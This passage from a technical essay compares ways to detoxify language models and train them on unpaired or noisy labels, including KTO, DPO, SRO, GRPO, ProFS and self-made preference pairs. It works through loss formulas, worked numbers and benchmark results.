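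SLHF doesn't reduce the number of labels a developer needs, because someone still has to train a preference model or find a language model that can act as judge. SLHF may help with detoxification by training a model to make a second attempt when a rewrite fails, similar to the repair step in *AMEND*.

### Where a new label is worth buying

If a developer can collect only a few more labels, they should label comparisons that the preference model gets wrong. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) search for these comparisons with another Stackelberg game. They train five preference models on separate parts of the data and use disagreement among the models as a sign of error.

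The variance of the five predictions measures how much the models disagree. If the models put the probability that one answer is better at 0.9, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.8, the variance is 0.002. If they put it at 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, the variance is 0.066. The leader writes an answer to a prompt and tries to keep the variance low. The follower sees the answer and writes an alternative that makes the variance as high as possible.

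The five models' average prediction was wrong more often where they disagreed more. On held-out comparisons, judged by a language model instead of humans, it was right 92.0% of the time on the tenth where they disagreed least and 59.4% on the tenth where they disagreed most. Labeling the most disputed tenth would therefore uncover about 41 errors per 100 labels, compared with 24 if the comparisons were chosen at random.

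The benefit of the game itself is less clear. Formenti and colleagues count a comparison as a find if its variance would put it in the top tenth for the untrained models and the average prediction is wrong. Of all the comparisons that the trained leader and follower wrote, 9.6% were finds, compared with 4.4% for the untrained pair. But this is the rate per comparison written, and writing comparisons is cheap. What costs money is labelling them, and here the order reverses:

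| Comparisons sent for labelling | Errors per 100 labels |
|---|---|
| Untrained pair, high disagreement | about 44 |
| Untrained pair, all | 34 |
| Trained pair, high disagreement | 30 |
| Trained pair, all | 19 |

The figure of 44 assumes that a tenth of the untrained pair's labelled comparisons had high disagreement, as in the larger sample used to set the threshold. Part of the untrained pair's lead comes from near-ties, where an error matters little. If we count only errors on clear preferences, where the stand-in judge favoured one answer more than 80% of the time, the error rates among high-disagreement comparisons are about 26 and 22 per 100. A developer with a small labelling budget would still do at least as well by having an ordinary model write many comparisons and labelling the most disputed ones.

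The errors that the trained pair finds could still be more useful, because they resemble those a model would exploit when trained against the preference model. Formenti and colleagues have not tested whether retraining the preference model on these errors makes it more robust.

A developer could apply the same search to toxicity by training several classifiers on separate parts of the Jigsaw data and looking for rewrites they disagree on. This might find disguised insults that some of the classifiers miss. It would not find mistakes that come from the Jigsaw labels, because all the classifiers would make the same mistakes and agree.

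## How these methods compare with preference-based fine-tuning

A developer who has only good-or-bad labels can train a model on them without a game. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues present in *KTO* (2024), trains language models on single outputs, each labelled desirable or undesirable. KTO appeared eight months before SRO, and Xie and colleagues cite it but do not test SRO against it.

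| | Data it needs | What it assumes | What it learns when every attempt at an input fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | A better and a worse output for the same input | The Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences | Nothing, unless someone ranks the failures or supplies a better output |
| KTO | Single outputs with their inputs, each labelled good or bad | A label means something without a comparison | To make the failures less likely |
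| SRO | Toxic sentences and a pass-or-fail screener | The screener is right, and the starting model already keeps the meaning | To make the failures less likely |
| GRPO with a classifier reward | Inputs, and a classifier to score several outputs for each | Differences between scores are meaningful | Nothing from pass-or-fail rewards; from graded scores, to favour the least bad failure |

KTO can't train a rewriter directly on Jigsaw comments, because the comments aren't rewrites of anything. The developer would have to sample rewrites and have a screener label them, as in SRO. To detoxify a model, a developer could split each comment and treat the second half as a good or bad continuation of the first.

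### KTO's loss and its reference point

Let $\ell=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ be the log-ratio of an output. Its KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\ell-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\ell)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

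The reference point $z_0$ comes from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge the outcome of a gamble as a gain or a loss relative to a baseline. DPO uses the rejected output of each pair as the baseline, while KTO uses the average log-ratio over everything the model might write, which equals the KL divergence from the reference model.

Computing that average would take a lot of sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from mismatched pairs. They pair each input in a batch with the output for the next input, average the log-ratios, and use 0 if the average is negative. For example, log-ratios of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5 give a $z_0$ of 0.3. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and both weights $\lambda$ are 1, an output with a log-ratio of 2 has a loss of 0.30 if it is desirable and 0.70 if it is undesirable.

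The reference point is supposed to discourage crude learning. If a model raises the probability of a good output by writing it after every input, $z_0$ rises along with $\ell$ and the loss doesn't fall. This sounds like a cure for a rewriter that answers every insult with "Have a nice day", but it isn't one. Ethayarajh and colleagues compute no gradient through $z_0$, so the update for a desirable output is

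$$\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad u=\beta(\ell-z_0)$$

The factor in front is always positive and largest when $\ell=z_0$. If the screener passes "Have a nice day", KTO keeps making it more likely, just as SRO does.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight on desirable outputs be 1 to 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones. If a rewriter passes a fifth of the time, each pass should therefore count four to six times as much as each failure. They suggest that tasks such as preventing toxicity, where avoiding bad outputs matters more, may need a larger total weight on undesirable outputs instead.

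### How close SRO comes to KTO

Without its copying penalty, SRO gives a passing rewrite a loss of $-\log\sigma(\beta\ell)$ and a failing one a loss of $-\log\sigma(-\beta\ell)$. Replacing $-\log\sigma$ with $1-\sigma$ and adding KTO's reference point turns these into KTO's loss with equal weights. KTO also normally trains on a fixed set of outputs, while SRO samples new ones throughout training.

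Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, had already analysed the logarithmic version six months before SRO. It is the standard loss for a classifier that separates good outputs from bad ones, with $\hat r=\beta\ell$ as its score. They prove that for any pair of outputs it is larger than the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l\big)\;<\;-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)-\log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

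Making the right-hand side small therefore makes the DPO loss small, and the right-hand side needs no pairs because each term involves only one output. But the right-hand side can be much larger than the DPO loss. With rewards of 2 for the good output and 1 for the bad one, the DPO loss is 0.31 and the classifier loss is 1.44. Jung and colleagues narrow this gap by subtracting the midpoint of the average good and average bad reward from both scores. Here the midpoint is 1.5, which lowers the classifier loss to 0.95. The shift serves much the same purpose as KTO's reference point.

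KTO differs from the logarithmic loss by using a reference point and omitting the logarithm, and both differences helped in Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. KTO scored 53.5%. It scored 49.5% without the reference point and 42.5% with the logarithm, not far above DPO's 40.0%. They report no run that both removes the reference point and adds the logarithm, which would give SRO's loss without its copying penalty.

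At SRO's settings, however, the two losses produce almost the same updates. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the probability of a failed rewrite, relative to the start of training, with KTO's reference point set to 0.

| Log-ratio of the failed rewrite | SRO, β = 0.01 | KTO, β = 0.01 | SRO, β = 0.5 | KTO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| −2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
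| 2 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 0.03 |

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the top of the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, SRO nearly doubles the gradient weight on a failed rewrite that the model has come to favour, while KTO reduces the weight almost to zero. With $\beta$ at 0.01, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments, both methods keep the weight constant. SRO's weight is twice as large, but this makes little difference with AdamW, which adjusts for the overall scale of the gradients.

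KTO with $\beta$ at 0.01, trained on the same sampled rewrites, should do about as badly as SRO without its copying penalty. Removing that penalty lowered SRO's J from 0.66 to 0.20. Neither the reference point nor Jung and colleagues' shift can replace the penalty, because each is a single number for a whole batch. The penalty compares each rewrite with its own input, which cancels the words they share.

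### Single labels against pairs

For general chat, training on single labels has worked about as well as training on preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on the same human feedback, using KTO for single labels and DPO for pairs. KTO's answers scored better in GPT-4 evaluations at all three sizes, with statistically significant differences at 7 and 30 billion. When they first fine-tuned the models on good answers, the two methods performed about equally. On Llama-7B, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the desirable outputs.

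Most of these labels came from splitting preference pairs, so KTO might have benefited indirectly from the comparisons. To check this, the team trained Mistral-7B with KTO on only one output per input, which removed 72% of the data. This model beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the outputs and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are nearly 4 points, so KTO probably did no worse with much less data.

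Jung and colleagues found that on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, KTO improved on the starting model by only about half as much as DPO. The plain classifier loss also did worse than DPO there. With the shift, it matched DPO on that dataset and beat it in two of their four combinations of model and dataset. Later work still treats KTO as a standard option for unpaired labels. *SLIME* (2026) describes it as matching or exceeding DPO, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to language models that don't write from left to right.

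### What preference tuning does to toxicity

DPO reduced toxicity more than KTO in a small direct comparison. Uppaal, He and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, with each method in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024). Their training pairs came from Lee and colleagues' 2024 study of DPO and toxicity. Each pair combines a Wikipedia sequence with a toxic counterpart generated by a steered language model. They then had the trained models continue the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that most often lead to toxic text, and scored the continuations with a classifier.

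| | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, untrained | 48.0 |
| KTO | 41.1 |
| DPO | 36.3 |
| Toxification Reversal, which edits activations | 27.9 |
| ProFS, which edits weights | 26.8 |
| DExperts, which steers each word as the model writes | 13.9 |

DPO removed about a quarter of the measured toxicity and KTO a seventh. KTO's result may depend on tuning, since Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's. They also found no difference between the methods on Pythia, a family of weaker models, so a result on GPT-2 may not hold for larger models. DExperts had by far the lowest toxicity, but its text was less fluent.

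Lee and colleagues also looked inside the model and concluded that DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of "toxic neurons", units whose output pushes the model towards toxic words. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tests this by taking the model before DPO and setting only those neurons to the values they have after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so the rest must come from many small changes elsewhere. Uppaal and colleagues found a similar pattern across layers, in which each layer contributes a little and the contributions nearly add up to the full effect.

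A developer may have preference pairs only in English. Dan and colleagues report that preference tuning can transfer to other languages, but less well when the model has seen little text in a language or represents it differently from English. They also cite work in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language broke a model's safety training in others. English pairs are therefore a reasonable starting point, but the developer still needs to test for toxicity in every language the model will be used in.

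Most of the evidence on preference tuning for text detoxification comes from contests. The SmurfCat team used preference tuning in the 2024 multilingual contest, which supplied parallel data in nine languages. A contest ranking can't show how much the preference step contributed, because teams also differ in their starting models and the data they add. These entries also don't test whether preference tuning can replace parallel data, since every team had parallel data.

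### Editing the weights instead

Uppaal and colleagues' own method, ProFS, changes the model without training it. It rests on the idea that a model represents toxicity along a few directions in the space of its internal vectors, so that removing those directions removes the toxicity. The procedure runs as follows at each of the higher layers:

1. Run the toxic and civil text of each pair through the model and subtract the civil vector from the toxic one. Content that the two share should cancel.
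2. Remove the part of each difference that lies along the average civil vector, which mostly encodes common words and punctuation.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of what remains, using singular value decomposition. For GPT-2 the team kept two directions, and for larger models ten.
4. Change the layer's weights so that its output has no component along those directions.

If $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the directions and $W$ the layer's weights, the edit is

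$$W_{\text{new}}=\Big(I-\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_iv_i^{\top}\Big)W$$

For example, if the only toxic direction is the horizontal axis of a plane, a layer that used to output (3, 2) now outputs (0, 2). In GPT-2, the two strongest directions corresponded to swear words and insults, and the next two to topics such as politics, so keeping too many directions would remove ordinary knowledge. Skipping step 2 is worse, because the model wrote nonsense even though its toxicity score fell to 9.9.

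ProFS reached its score of 26.8 with 500 preference pairs, while DPO used 2,000. ProFS clearly reduced toxicity with as few as 50 pairs. The edit slightly raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 29.7 to 32.5, compared with 29.9 after DPO. On Mistral-7B, it lowered average accuracy on seven general tasks from 64.2% to 63.6%, while DPO raised it to 65.3%.

ProFS saves labels but still needs matched pairs. If a developer subtracted an unrelated civil comment from each toxic one, the differences would contain the change of topic as well as the toxicity. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, avoid pairs altogether by using toxic text alone. They first fine-tune GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech to make a toxic model. Then they generate text that the original model finds likely and the toxic model finds unlikely, using the score

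$$s(x)=\log p_{\text{base}}(x)-\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)$$

Suppose that after "My brother is an", the original model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.2 and "engineer" 0.1, while the toxic model gives them 0.6 and 0.02. The ratios of the original model's probabilities to the toxic model's are 1/3 and 5, so the method is fifteen times as likely to write "engineer" as "idiot". It also excludes words that are implausible under the original model, because they would often make the text incoherent. A developer can then fine-tune any model on the resulting text.

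Lu and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, this fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction to the hate-speech training. They report that fine-tuning on text generated with GPT-2 also made OPT, Falcon and LLaMA-2 less toxic. But they compared the method with prompting, steering and weight arithmetic, not with DPO, so it is unclear what a developer would lose by not using preference pairs.

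### When the model makes its own pairs

The argument for learning from unpaired data depends on preference pairs being hard to get. If the model can produce both halves of a pair and judge which is better, the shortage disappears. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (January 2026) describes such a method, called self-reflective detoxification. The model first answers a set of prompts and marks the expressions in its answers that it considers toxic. The 50 most frequent form a list of warning signs. The model then continues new prompts, and whenever it writes a listed expression, it judges whether the sentence is toxic. If so, it rewrites the sentence and continues from the new version. Each original and its rewrite become a preference pair for DPO.

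The method was tested on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit toxicity about social groups. The table gives the percentage of continuations that Perspective API, an outside toxicity scorer, rated as toxic.

| | Untrained | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | Self-made pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3 | 30.1 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
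| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.1 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 13.7 |

Pairs that the models generated themselves worked better than human and ChatGPT-written ones on every model, and general knowledge scores held steady or rose slightly. But the comparison favours the self-made pairs, because the models built them from 20,000 ToxiGen prompts and were tested on another 4,000 from the same dataset. ParaDetox consists of swearing on social media, so training on it prepares a model poorly for the implicit prejudice in ToxiGen. The team would have to test all the models on a third dataset to show that self-made pairs are better in themselves.

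One objection to this approach is that it replaces the annotators' errors with the judge's. How often the judge errs depends on the model. On ToxiGen sentences with known labels, Llama-3.1-8B missed no toxic sentences and wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless ones, while Llama-3.2-3B missed 9.5% and wrongly flagged 4.7%. If a third of the smaller model's continuations are toxic and it judges them as accurately as the ToxiGen sentences, about 9% of its pairs would start from a harmless sentence, and training on those pairs would teach it to avoid harmless text.

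Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest judge of the four, ended up with the lowest toxicity, so judging errors of this size evidently don't prevent large improvements on ToxiGen. They may matter more for text unlike ToxiGen, such as dialect, where the judge could be wrong much more often. The word list also misses some toxic text, since a sentence that contains no listed expression never reaches the judge. Perspective API scores offer some independent evidence that the gains are real, because the model never trained against them. In another test on Llama-3.2-3B, 14.4% of continuations were toxic with CMD, which uses Perspective API to build its data, compared with 11.4% with the team's self-made pairs.

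The case for SRO is weaker when the developer has a capable instruction-following model, because that model can generate its own preference pairs. SRO's T5 paraphraser couldn't judge its own text or rewrite it on request, so it needed a screener. But a model that judges its own text, as in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, can reinforce its own biases.

### Which methods tolerate wrong labels

Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the text. For an output that is really good, KTO's expected loss with equal weights is

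$$(1-\epsilon)\big[1-\sigma(u)\big]+\epsilon\,\sigma(u)=\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\big[1-\sigma(u)\big]$$

This is the loss with correct labels, multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$, plus a constant. As long as $\epsilon$ is below one half, random label errors therefore slow KTO's training but don't change where the loss is minimized.

The logarithmic loss, by contrast, has its lowest expected value when $\sigma(\beta\ell)=1-\epsilon$, so with 10% wrong labels it stops raising a good output's probability once $\beta\ell$ reaches about 2.2. DPO has the same limit on the gap between the two rewards. But at SRO's $\beta$ of 0.01, the limit corresponds to a log-ratio of 220, which a short sentence can't reach. This limit therefore can't explain why overriding a tenth of the screener's verdicts roughly halved SRO's J.

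A developer who knows the error rate can correct DPO for it. If $L$ is the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $L'$ is the loss with the label reversed, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde L=\frac{(1-\epsilon)L-\epsilon L'}{1-2\epsilon}$$

For a pair with a reward gap of 1 in the right direction, $L$ is 0.313 and $L'$ is 1.313. If 10% of labels are wrong, the corrected loss is 0.188 for a right label and 1.438 for a wrong one. Their weighted average is 0.313, the same loss that correct labels would give. The correction makes individual updates vary more, and the variation grows as $\epsilon$ approaches one half, where the formula stops working because the labels carry no information.

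Disagreement between annotators raises a related problem. Suppose 60% of them prefer "That's a bad idea" to "That's a dumb idea", and the reference model is three times as likely to write "dumb". With $\beta$ at 0.5, DPO's ideal solution multiplies the odds of "bad" by 2.25, so the model still writes "dumb" more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that this can happen and that KTO's update always moves towards the majority's choice, which they count as an advantage. But by the calculation above, KTO would treat a 51% majority much like a unanimous one, given enough training. That is a drawback when most annotators find a word offensive but a community uses it harmlessly. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many ideas of fairness.

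ProFS tolerates far more reversed labels than DPO. Uppaal and colleagues reversed up to half of the pairs and found that ProFS's results hardly changed. Reversing a pair turns the difference $d$ into $-d$, but the decomposition depends only on products such as $dd^{\top}$, which stay the same. DPO's first update is roughly an average of the same differences, so they cancel out when half are reversed. ProFS finds the directions in which the two texts differ and hardly uses the information about which is toxic. Its tolerance for reversed labels doesn't extend to pairs in which both texts are toxic or the texts differ mainly in topic.

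GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards can magnify a rare screening mistake. Suppose all four rewrites of a sentence are toxic and the screener wrongly passes one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the rewrite that passed gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. SRO would push all four with about equal strength. If the screener wrongly passes 5% of toxic rewrites, this error affects 19% of the groups in which every rewrite is toxic, and those are the groups a weak rewriter produces most often.

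All these calculations assume random errors. But a real screener makes systematic errors, as does the judge in self-reflective detoxification, and collecting labels from a different source helps more against these than changing the loss.

### The comparison nobody has run

Existing studies cover only parts of the question. For rewriting, Xie and colleagues compared SRO with DPO on passing rewrites alone. Yu and colleagues compared GRPO with ordinary fine-tuning, but on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how GRPO would compare with SRO on a T5 paraphraser. For model detoxification, Uppaal and colleagues compared DPO, KTO and editing on GPT-2. In AdvGame, a judge that compared two replies led to a safer model than one that scored each reply separately, which suggests that pairwise comparisons can be useful when a model supplies them without human labeling.

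No published experiment seems to compare SRO with KTO or GRPO using the same starting model and test set. Such an experiment would take few resources. Each method would start from Xie and colleagues' T5 paraphraser, use the same SVM and toxic sentences, and sample the same number of rewrites. The evaluation would use the ParaDetox test set, the untrained T5 as a baseline, and several random seeds, with human judges rating a sample of the outputs. KTO should run with $\beta$ at both 0.01 and its usual default of 0.1.

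The loss functions suggest that KTO at 0.01 should score close to SRO without its copying penalty. GRPO should score better than that, even without a penalty, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all four rewrites begin with "That's a", the training updates for those words cancel, leaving only the updates for the words that differ. If KTO at 0.01 matched full SRO instead, the copying penalty would have to work for some reason other than cancelling shared words.
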